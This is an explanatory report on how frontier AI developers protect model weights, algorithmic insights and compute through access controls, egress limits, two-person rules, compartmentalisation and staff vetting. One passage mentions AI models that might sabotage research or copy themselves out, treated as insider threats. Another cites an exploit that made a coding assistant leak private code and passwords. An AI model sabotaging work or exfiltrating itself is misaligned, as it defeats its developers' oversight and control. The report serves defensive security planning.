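# Staffing and access controls as security measures at frontier AI developers

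## What AI developers protect, and how staff can expose it

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. It owns a few assets that rivals, criminals and foreign governments badly want, and it must give its own staff access to those assets in order to use them. It has two kinds of tools for managing this risk. An access control is any rule or device, physical or digital, that decides who may reach an asset and what they may do with it. A retention measure keeps skilled people in their jobs, either by making it difficult or impossible to leave (a coercive measure, such as a contract that bars work for a competitor) or by making it attractive to stay (an incentive-based measure, such as pay or company shares). Whether keeping staff also protects a company's secrets depends on what could be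 stolen, though people often discuss the two together as if it did.

### Three assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, the American policy research organisation, explained the saving to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. By the estimates of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas generating text with a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, because the company does not monitor a copy running on somebody else's machines, and further training can remove the refusals built into the model. *AI Security Priorities*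 (2026) adds the danger that the thief then passes the model, without its safeguards, on to others. Newer models soon overtake a stolen one, which lowers its value to a competitor but not to someone who wants to do serious harm with it. Nevo thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise be.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. A thief can apply a stolen insight to several generations of models, though it doesn't provide a working model by itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls this a generative advantage. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the method before its inventors published it could have made every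 language model they trained afterwards far more usable. The study also cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

The value of a stolen insight depends on whether the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Better algorithms let a developer do more with its computing power but don't replace it, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit clever algorithms with part of its success in matching leading American models on several benchmarks with far less computing. Yet in July 2026 its chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000, according to leaked remarks in Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

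The computing cluster is also an asset in its own right. It consists of one or more data centres with up to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a thief who controls it can train and run models. Theft here mostly means using the machines without permission. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 intruders reached the development machines of Fireworks, a company that runs AI systems for other businesses, and started their own job on them. An enemy may also prefer to damage a cluster rather than use it. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* records that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Because the cluster holds the model weights, whoever controls the machines may also be close to obtaining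 the weights.

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without taking any of the three. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent customer accounts, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Vetting staff or paying them more will not stop this, because customers do the copying.

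### Why weights stay on a server and insights do not

Much of the protection for model weights comes from their size. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so no one can memorise them or read them out over the telephone. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls them uniquely defensible for this reason. Moving the file takes time and leaves traces, and a developer can slow a thief further with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. Most people who work with a model need only to send it questions or run tests on it. RAND (2024), in its earlier report on securing model weights, proposed giving them an interface that allows this without letting them copy the file.

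An insight can exist in several places at once. The same training recipe may be code on a laptop, a page in an internal wiki, a diagram on a whiteboard and something six people remember, and guarding one copy does not protect the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that determine how exposed an insight is: how large and complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is held, and whether outsiders can infer it from the behaviour of the finished product. An employee can pass on a prompt format in a few sentences. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for a departing engineer to memorise, but the engineer may well remember which parts mattered and which experiments failed.

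The study found no strong relation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Its best example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A person could give that mechanism away in a chat at a party. When the RAND team extended its list of attack methods from weights to insights, it added six. One is a technical trick with poisoned training data. The other five involve former employees, conversations that draw information out of people, watching or listening from outside a building, doing so from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder.

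A developer can assess who might expose its model weights by listing everyone able to read the files, and that list should be fairly short. Doing the same for research insights is harder because the developer has to find out what each person knows and whom they talk to. The two assets overlap, since weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, but a company may reasonably protect them to different degrees.

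### Attackers and security levels

Most of this debate now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report. The report sorts attacks into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them. It also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should withstand attacks at the capacity with the same number. The budget for each capacity is an upper bound for a single operation.

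| Attacker | People, time and budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some security training, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop them |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have much less, but start with access | SL3: likely to stop them |
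| OC4: routine operations of the leading state agencies | 100 people from several trades, a year, $10 million | SL4: likely to stop most of them |
| OC5: the few top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most of them |

The assurance weakens towards the bottom of the table. Even for SL5, the claim is only that it could plausibly stop most attacks.

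An insider is a person with authorised access, such as an employee, a contractor or a supplier's employee, who could misuse it or whom an outsider could exploit. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but RAND places both at SL3 because a robust defence costs about the same against either. RAND concedes that the defences only partly overlap, so a company could spend heavily on keeping criminals out of its network and still be vulnerable to its own staff. SL3 also does not fully address insiders backed by a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce their main structural defence against planted operatives only at the fourth level, and warn that such people remain hard to detect even then.

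Outsiders cannot easily judge which security level developers have reached. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put every company below SL3 at the time, which would mean that none could count on stopping an insider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some developers have committed to securing weights against criminals and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. It also states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. However, RAND had already counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked permanently. According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, the intruders who breached Fireworks in October 2026 also reached incomplete weights belonging to customers, though Fireworks hosts other companies' models and is not a frontier developer.

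### Four events that look alike

"An employee took our secrets" can describe at least four different things, and a measure that deals with one may do nothing about another.

The most common way staff expose protected information, and usually the most innocent, is by changing jobs and taking what they know with them. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, co-lead of Google's Gemini models and one of the inventors of the transformer, announced that he was joining OpenAI (The Indian Express, *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies*). People who change jobs can expose information without copying files or intending harm. They may not even know which parts of their knowledge their old employer considers its own.

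Copying files differs both legally and practically from remembering information. According to BakerHostetler's *When Trusted Access Becomes a Threat*, former Google engineer Linwei Ding took hundreds of confidential documents about AI chips and used them to build a company in China. A San Francisco court convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Unlike remembering, copying leaves records that a company can look for. Employees can also copy files long before they resign, or without resigning at all.

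Outsiders can also recruit or pressure an employee. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists five traditional motives for betraying access: compromise, revenge, ideology, money and ego. Bribery is the simplest approach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a form of extortion in which the recruiter talks an employee into a seemingly minor breach, reveals afterwards that it was serious, and threatens to expose them unless they keep helping. A state can also train its own candidate and wait for the company to hire them. In all these cases, the attacker has a strong reason to want the employee to keep their job.

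Staff can expose sensitive information through carelessness, without deciding to betray anybody. Someone might describe a result in too much detail at a conference, work on a train with the screen in view, or leave a password in shared code. A skilled questioner can cause such lapses by steering a friendly technical conversation, and AI researchers make good targets because their profession values open discussion.

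Retention, the share of staff still employed after a stated period, directly measures departures and little else. A company could keep every researcher for ten years and still lose its weights in the second year to one who took a bribe. It could also lose half a team but little of value if rivals had already found the same techniques, since some insights confer an advantage for only weeks, though others do so for years. Retention may be indirectly linked to security because contented staff have fewer reasons for revenge, but turnover figures cannot establish motives. Evidence on secrecy is limited because breach reports and convictions include only incidents that someone noticed and made public. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public.

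### Few people, many bidders

Suitable staff are scarce, which makes it harder for a developer to be strict with them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines the relevant group as those who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems, which is far fewer people than use AI at work. Only a fraction of this group have worked at the frontier. TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* describes how Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI all recruit from this pool and from one another. These companies offer more than pay, since leading researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what the company builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

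Governments have begun to treat the same people as a national resource. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) examined how the United States could supply enough of them, and put labour at 29 to 49 per cent of frontier developers' total costs.

Because skilled staff are scarce, they have a say in how much security they will put up with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protection at the two highest levels to reshape how a company operates, with restrictions on travel, remote work and contact between teams. A researcher who finds these restrictions intolerable can usually find another employer, and will take the insights with them. A control that protects the weights may therefore cause the company to lose some of its know-how.

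### The question and five answers

Which mix of access controls and retention measures protects which asset, and at what cost? Five views compete.

- Restrict access: let as few people as possible reach the weights and the machines, so that most staff have nothing to steal.
- Vet and separate staff: accept that many employees must know sensitive things, but check their backgrounds, show each of them only the part their job requires (compartmentalisation), and watch for misuse.
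- Limit where staff can work and travel: keep people who carry valuable knowledge in their heads out of the reach of rivals and foreign intelligence services.
- Reward those who stay: use pay, shares, computing resources and worthwhile work to hold people whom no contract can hold for long.
- Keep discussion open and movement free: treat some leakage as the price of fast research, because secrecy and restraint slow a company's own work and drive good people away.

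## The case for keeping weights and compute in few hands

People who want to restrict access assume that an employee will eventually take a bribe, believe a false story or leave a door open, and that the employer cannot know in advance who it will be. They therefore want systems in which no single person, however senior or trusted, can remove the weights. RAND set out this position in its 2024 report on model weights. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI developers, data-centre companies and government, has since worked out what it would mean at the highest security level.

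Loyalty protects a company less than its managers may think, because a recruiter does not have to ask anyone to be disloyal. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and tailor the story to the target. If an employee thinks the company should be more open, or that AI is advancing too fast, the recruiter can offer a plan to change that. Cuba recruited Ana Montes by appealing to her opposition to American policy in Central America, and she spied from inside US intelligence for well over a decade.

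Staff mistakes can do as much damage as deliberate harm. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update. In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. Vetting would not have helped in either case, because the staff involved meant no harm.

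The argument rests largely on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and looked for real attacks on other organisations that used each attack method it listed. Its interviewees generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. This evidence is about secrecy, specifically how feasible a theft would be, and has no bearing on whether staff stay.

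### Permission to reach the weights

A developer can protect only the copies of its weights that it knows about. At SL2, RAND allows researchers to keep several copies on servers, but not on laptops, as long as the company controls copying or searches its network for stray copies. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make their own copies. Anyone who needs another copy, perhaps to set up a new data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Most of the later controls depend on this step, because a thief could bypass all of them by stealing a forgotten copy from a badly protected server.

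Each employee gets only the access their job requires, and fewer people get the more dangerous kinds of access. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code against the weights under an output cap, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them.

Most other staff would use an interface that never gives them the weights. Testing a chatbot only requires the interface to carry text in and out, but adjusting the model's behaviour through further training also requires a way to pass numbers forward through the model and corrections back. RAND would have the security team certify that these functions are hard to abuse, since even a function that returns one weight at a time could reveal them all to a user who calls it enough times. Researchers who want to run arbitrary code would do so under a limit on output or in a sealed room without a network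 connection. RAND concedes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings meets none of these conditions, because it gives the user full access to the weights.

Access should also expire. An engineer who needed the weights for a repair in March should not still have access in June, when somebody may have stolen the engineer's password. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, all permissions lapse unless the holder renews them.

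Anthropic combines time-limited access with the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. According to the company's May 2025 report on its security measures, an employee who needs the weights proves their identity with a physical security key and writes down a reason. A second person then approves or refuses the request at the time it is made. Approved access expires automatically after a limited period. A thief with one stolen account therefore cannot get access to the weights without deceiving or recruiting a second person, and every legitimate use of the weights leaves a written explanation.

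A two-person rule can fail if the two colleagues conspire, or if one is busy and approves whatever a friend asks for. The US standards agency NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair does not always work together. An attacker may also bypass the second person. RAND warns about features that let a programmer force a change through without review, and at SL4 it recommends waiting at least 24 hours before a proposed change to the code that guards the weights takes effect. Without that delay, an intruder who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change on one and approve it on the other while staff were asleep.

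*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the Task Force's first draft, calls for software to enforce the two-person rule cryptographically, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person's half works alone. At least one of the two must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The stated reason for requiring pairs is that a private company cannot vet people well enough to trust any of them alone against a capable state.

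### Signed code and logs

An authorized person can still run a program that copies the weights, either deliberately or because someone has tampered with the program. The Task Force's draft therefore places them in weight enclaves, isolated parts of the network whose chips run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Many researchers like to open a session and try things out as they go, which they cannot do inside an enclave.

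Signing each piece of code does not fully prevent leaks. Thiergart and colleagues describe a composition attack, in which an intruder who controls the host computer combines small, authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. The chip could refuse any sequence that the company has not approved. Or the company could bundle operations into larger blocks and verify beforehand that no combination of them leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these methods are feasible for ordinary training and research.

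Anthropic has adopted a milder version. The company requires extra review for some changes to code connected with the weights, has programmers sign their changes, and lets only approved programs run on staff computers. It uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes so that the checks do not slow engineers down too much.

Logs help a company discover a theft in time to stop it. RAND recommends that companies record every sensitive use of the weights from SL2 upwards, in a log that people can add to but not edit. At SL4, a one-way link carries the records to a separate network, so an intruder who controls the main system cannot erase them. Monitoring software at that level must raise an alarm at any communication that does not match a small set of known uses. RAND also suggests a honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has any reason to open. Many of the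 experts it consulted thought honeypots were ineffective, although Anthropic uses them.

### The egress limit

The larger the file, the longer an egress limit delays its theft. Suppose a model's weights consist of one trillion parameters (individual numbers) of one byte each, or 8 trillion bits in total. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second needs about 13 minutes to send the file out. At 1 megabit per second, the theft takes about 93 days, which gives the security team many chances to notice. The table also includes a much tighter limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, which RAND gives as an example for a server on which researchers may run any code they like.

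| Speed of the connection | Weights (1 terabyte) | Description of a method (10 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes | Under a hundred-thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | Under a tenth of a second |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | About 285 years | About 90 seconds |

The last column shows why the limit protects weights but not insights. Ten kilobytes, a few pages of text, is enough to explain a training technique to another specialist, and a connection too slow to send that much would be too slow for nearly any work.

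Even for weights, 93 days is optimistic. A thief can round each weight to four bits and still have a model that performs decently, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of its size. On that assumption, defenders have about nine days if the thief uses the slower connection.

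Tighter limits interfere more with legitimate use. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting a protected site's total output in a year to perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights, though it notes that the threshold needs more research. For the one-terabyte model, that is about 13 kilobits per second, some eighty times tighter than the one-megabit connection. The whole site could send out roughly 300 words of text a second. That might be enough for a research group, but not for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, unless the company divided the service among a great many small protected sites. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them both ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

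Thiergart and colleagues would save bandwidth by keeping data-intensive systems inside the enclave and sending out only finished results. For example, a model's answer could leave without its intermediate reasoning. They want hardware to enforce the cap so that it holds even if the thief has defeated every other defence undetected. The method requires the model to be much larger than the data that must legitimately leave the enclave. As RAND also observes, rate limits would lose most of their value if small models became dangerous enough to be worth protecting.

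### Machines, doors and outside operators

Software limits fail if an attacker controls the computer they run on, so the higher security levels rely more on securing the machines themselves. At SL4, RAND recommends that the company remove cameras, speakers and wireless components from machines that hold weights, and fill their USB ports with glue. It also recommends confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a sealed part of the chip that runs only approved code. The experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step.

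The strongest form of access control would be an AI chip that can refuse its host computer access to the weights, even when an administrator with full privileges asks for it. Thiergart and colleagues want such a chip, but they say that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell processors still depends on the host's main processor and that commercial suppliers do not claim to resist physical attacks. Designers have to include such features before manufacture, so a developer who wants them in 2029 must start talking to suppliers years earlier.

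RAND's security levels restrict physical access as well as digital access. At SL3, every route from a public space to the machines has at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints, and guards check for intruders often, perhaps every hour. Staff also search the premises for unauthorised devices about once a month. SL4 bars phones and laptops from the protected area and requires further approval for entry even when two employees arrive together.

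Someone who can start a large computing job may not need to enter the building or open the weights file. The job could read the weights, train a model for somebody else or use up machines that the company needs. The chips in the Task Force's enclaves run only signed code, so the people who can approve and sign code control which jobs run. Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose which commands need two people, with an emphasis on those involving protected models or their encryption keys. Launching a run above a certain size would be a natural addition.

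AI models will increasingly start computing jobs too. The draft is written mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, where models would propose experiments and carry them out. These experiments would run with few privileges on confined machines outside the enclaves. The draft treats a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as another insider threat, but leaves most of the specific defences to later versions.

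Renting computers can give people the developer did not hire access to its weights. A cloud company's technicians may be able to touch the machines that hold the weights, and its administrators may control the underlying software. At SL3, RAND bars outside services from accessing the weights and requires machines not shared with other customers. It doubts that standard cloud service can meet SL4, where the developer's equipment must at least have its own room.

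Anthropic requires companies that host its models to apply equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protection against insiders and approval before anyone gains access. Such a contract sets a standard, but the developer still has to trust the host to enforce it among its own staff. Chips that keep the weights encrypted would reduce this dependence, because the host's staff could run the machines without being able to read the weights.

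### RAND's SL3 plan and the SL5 draft

Two documents from 2026 turn these principles into detailed requirements. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August, lists 262 controls adapted from a NIST catalogue widely used by the American government. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible, and are designed for a company to introduce step by step within six to 12 months. If that timetable is realistic, the main obstacles to SL3 are money, inconvenience and management's priorities, since the necessary technology exists.

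SL5 is a much larger undertaking. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft focuses on buildings, chips and other things that a company must order years ahead.

Thiergart and colleagues start with an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites linked by encrypted lines, each passing through two encryption devices from different manufacturers in case one has a flaw. The weight enclaves sit inside this network, each within a single building. Two enclaves may not connect directly, so anyone moving more data between them than the egress limit permits has to carry it on encrypted disks. Developers who spread one training run over several data centres would have to change their methods or stop doing this, and Thiergart and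 colleagues ask for ideas on how to avoid that.

Such isolation would cripple a company whose business depended on serving customers over the internet. The paper predicts that it will become more bearable as more of the models' value comes from doing research inside the company. That is a forecast about the industry's economics, and a developer that still depended on its chatbot would find isolation harder to adopt.

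The network's equipment and every place where staff can use the network must be inside a Red Zone, a room or building that follows the American government's rules for handling secret intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, generally without windows, that muffles conversation and blocks radio signals. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and the rooms have no cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops one person from slipping in behind another.

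Only holders of SenL-5, the highest of the draft's five private clearance levels, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' repair staff and employees one clearance level down, needs a continuous escort, and the company logs what they do. The draft also calls for researchers to be able to experiment quickly on the wider network outside the enclaves. But that network is also in Red Zones, so a researcher without SenL-5 would apparently have to work all day beside someone who has it. Either the rule will need to be relaxed or a lot of people will need to be cleared.

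Specialists disagree about whether these measures would be enough, or more than enough. Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 thought its SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged SL5 unattainable at the time and expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about securing finished models while they run. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for this, with strict internal partitions, links that carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that components behave as intended. RAND holds that companies could build them now with proven technology. Running a finished model is more predictable than the constant experimentation of research, so success with these facilities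 would not settle whether a whole company can work at SL5.

### What the companies have committed to

Anthropic has published the most detail about its controls. In May 2025 it activated protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a level on its own scale that does not correspond exactly to SL3. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls and singled out its limits on outbound data as unusual, though still preliminary. It expected to lower these limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights before somebody noticed. Its engineers had already had to find out how data was leaving their systems, which made suspicious traffic easier to spot. At the time, 5.2 per cent of employees worked in security or closely related roles.

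The standard's scope had a large exception for "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This group includes engineers with legitimate access, even if they are not especially cunning. The two-party control would still hinder them, but Anthropic did not claim to be highly protected against them.

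In February 2026, Anthropic changed the status of its security goals in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to its models' abilities. The goals are now in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic calls them ambitious but achievable while making clear that they are "no hard commitments". Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched them and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Outsiders can now follow progress against published targets, but the company can miss a target without breaking its own policy.

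Google DeepMind adopted the SL scale directly in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended protection at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, uses the company's own terms and requires security controls of a matching standard for any model that reaches the "High" capability threshold. OpenAI had not yet worked out what controls a model at the "Critical" threshold would need, and committed to halting further development of any such model until it had.

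OpenAI also tightened its everyday security in 2025. The Financial Times reported that July that the company had begun to keep some of its technology on offline computers and to control entry to certain rooms with fingerprint scans. It blocked outside internet connections by default, and staff needed explicit approval to open one. OpenAI also restricted knowledge of sensitive projects, and employees had to check that a colleague belonged to a project before discussing it in a shared office. The offline machines and blocked connections mainly protect files, while the rule about conversation is meant to protect insights. OpenAI had reason to worry about both, since a hacker reportedly entered its internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, according to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

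Outside estimates of companies' security levels have risen. In 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* placed all the companies below SL3, and a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at that level. The newer estimate may be generous, since a company that excludes employees with access to the weights from its security standard, as Anthropic did in May 2025, has not fully met SL3.

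*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. An unauthorised group used access that the company had given an outside contractor to reach its Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Controls on copying the weights cannot prevent this kind of incident, because people can use a model through somebody else's access without stealing the weights.

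## The case for vetting, separating and monitoring staff

A researcher can explain a new training method over dinner without access to the weights or the data centre, and limits on outgoing data cannot prevent it. Proponents of staff-focused security therefore think that a company's ability to protect its algorithmic insights depends on whom it hires, how much it tells each of them, and whether anyone notices when something is wrong. They do not object to enclaves or limits on outgoing data, but argue that the methods behind a company's next model could still leak with all of these in place.

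An attacker who wants a model's weights usually has to enter the network, gain wider permissions, find the file and send it out, and defenders can stop the theft at any of these steps. An employee who already understands a method only has to pass it on, and may do so in a conversation that nobody records.

### Twenty experts and 44 attack routes

The main evidence for this view is RAND's study of algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026. The study centred on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, ten in the room and ten by completing worksheets in their own time. Participants judged which of 44 attack routes were feasible for each class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states, and which defences would work. The team also conducted eight 45-minute interviews.

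The experts consistently put human intelligence first. In the study, this category covers bribery, planted job candidates and other ways of getting secrets from staff, as well as pressure on the company itself, for example from an investor whose funding had seemed harmless. The experts also worried about accidental disclosures. They thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit a former employee, because the attack relies on lapses by people at the company and takes little skill.

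Expert opinion is useful here because victims keep most espionage secret, and people who work in the field may know of cases that never reach a court. But their opinions cannot show how often secrets are lost by each route. The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which RAND combined into a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many of them thought an attack was feasible, though it may still be rare.

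The choice of experts also matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted four participants with expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. Such a panel is better able to judge how a spy would approach a laboratory than how the defences would affect the laboratory's work. Professional background also seems to have influenced the answers. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential. Both groups overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence were primary risks. These findings all concern secrecy, and the study has no figures on how many staff would stay under the rules it describes.

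### From need-to-know to living on site

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation. RAND sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which apply in addition to the levels for model weights and match the same five classes of attacker. It describes what a company would probably have to do to keep a given insight from a given attacker, but takes no position on which insights deserve protection. ISL1 adds little to ordinary computer security, so staff would only start to work differently at ISL2.

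| Level | How the company divides knowledge | What it requires of staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it | Security training and a structured exit procedure; the company also protects whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, membership lists and their own nondisclosure agreements | Screening of new hires, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research |
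| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Reporting of relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, remote work only from approved places, compulsory holidays |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Official clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work on insights, travel restrictions, possibly living quarters on site |

At ISL2, need-to-know is little more than a habit. For example, a team that finds a better way to clean training data tells the engineers who will use it instead of posting the result for the whole company. RAND expects this to cost little and thinks many developers may already do it.

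At ISL3, the company formalises the habit by dividing its knowledge into separate areas, giving each a codeword and listing the people who may know about it. Staff can use the codeword to book a room or request computing time without revealing what the project is. The login system prevents researchers who are not on the list from opening the files. OpenAI applied the same idea to conversation in 2024, when staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project behind its o1 model before discussing it with them. RAND expects the rules to start interfering noticeably with work at this level, although defence contractors and other security-conscious firms already work under similar ones.

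At ISL4, the company no longer relies on ordinary file permissions, which a system administrator can often override. The operating system keeps compartments apart, and encryption prevents even a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another. RAND intends this mainly as a defence against employees planted by a state, who should then be able to reach only one area of the company's knowledge.

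At ISL5, the most sensitive insights stay on isolated networks in approved buildings, and the company allows no exceptions, even when systems fail. People who know those insights accept limits on where they live, where they travel and what they read. RAND warns that arranging the buildings and the supply of cleared staff could take years, so a company that may need them has to start long before it is sure that it will.

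Dividing staff into compartments limits the damage from a leak far more than it reduces the number of leaks. Suppose that 200 researchers each have a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking what they know in a given year, independently of one another. If they all know all the company's methods, the chance that somebody leaks the whole set is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If they are divided into ten compartments of 20, the chance of a leak somewhere in the company is still 63 per cent, but the chance for any particular compartment is about 10 per cent, and a thief who wants the whole set needs a source in all ten. These numbers are invented, and leaks might not be independent, because a recruiter could work through a group of friends, but the conclusion would still hold.

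Separating staff hurts research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out the ISL5 ban on belonging to two top compartments as particularly hard for AI research, where people often need to draw on several fields at once. Whoever decides which methods go into the next model will also probably need to understand most of them. A company can keep the group with this knowledge small but can hardly eliminate it, and a foreign intelligence service would naturally target its members first.

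AI tools can also undo the separation. A coding assistant with access to the company's entire codebase may suggest a technique from one compartment to a programmer in another, without anyone breaking a rule. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, that let attackers extract source code and passwords from other people's private projects. At ISL4, RAND would ban coding assistants that run on outside machines. A company would presumably also need to limit each in-house assistant to one compartment, which would make the assistants less useful.

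### Grading people by their access

Compartments limit what each person can give away, but the company still has to decide who gets into each one. The SL5 Task Force proposes a private clearance scale with five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Thiergart and colleagues grade each position by its access to protected models and critical infrastructure, so a senior manager with no access to either could rank below a junior engineer who maintains the servers.

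Checks, monitoring and obligations increase with the level. At SenL-1, employees undergo baseline checks and sign a standard nondisclosure agreement, and the company periodically reviews their activity. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators interview employees and the people who vouch for them. The company closely monitors what the most trusted staff do in compartmented systems, gives custodians of particular assets their own rules, and places restrictions on them after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues present the scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance.

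A developer that adopted the scale to protect insights would need to define access carefully. Someone who devises training methods on a whiteboard may never need to open the model weights, so a company that graded positions only by contact with models and machines might place its best-informed researcher near the bottom of the scale.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online journal Just Security, proposes stricter checks for foreign employees with more sensitive access. Most would face only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would answer questions about their foreign contacts. For the few who can move a model's raw weights or switch off its safeguards, a company could adapt the American government's security clearance guidelines, which consider foreign influence, foreign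 loyalties and financial vulnerability. These candidates would complete a detailed questionnaire, and the checks would continue after hiring.

Continued checks matter because an applicant with a clean record may fall into debt three years later or start a relationship with someone who is hiding their motives. RAND notes that foreign intelligence services have long used romantic relationships to reach people with secrets, and that the small community of frontier researchers, who meet at the same conferences, gives them many opportunities to do so. The ISL4 duty to report relationships responds to this risk, but few technology companies have ever asked their staff to accept such an intrusion.

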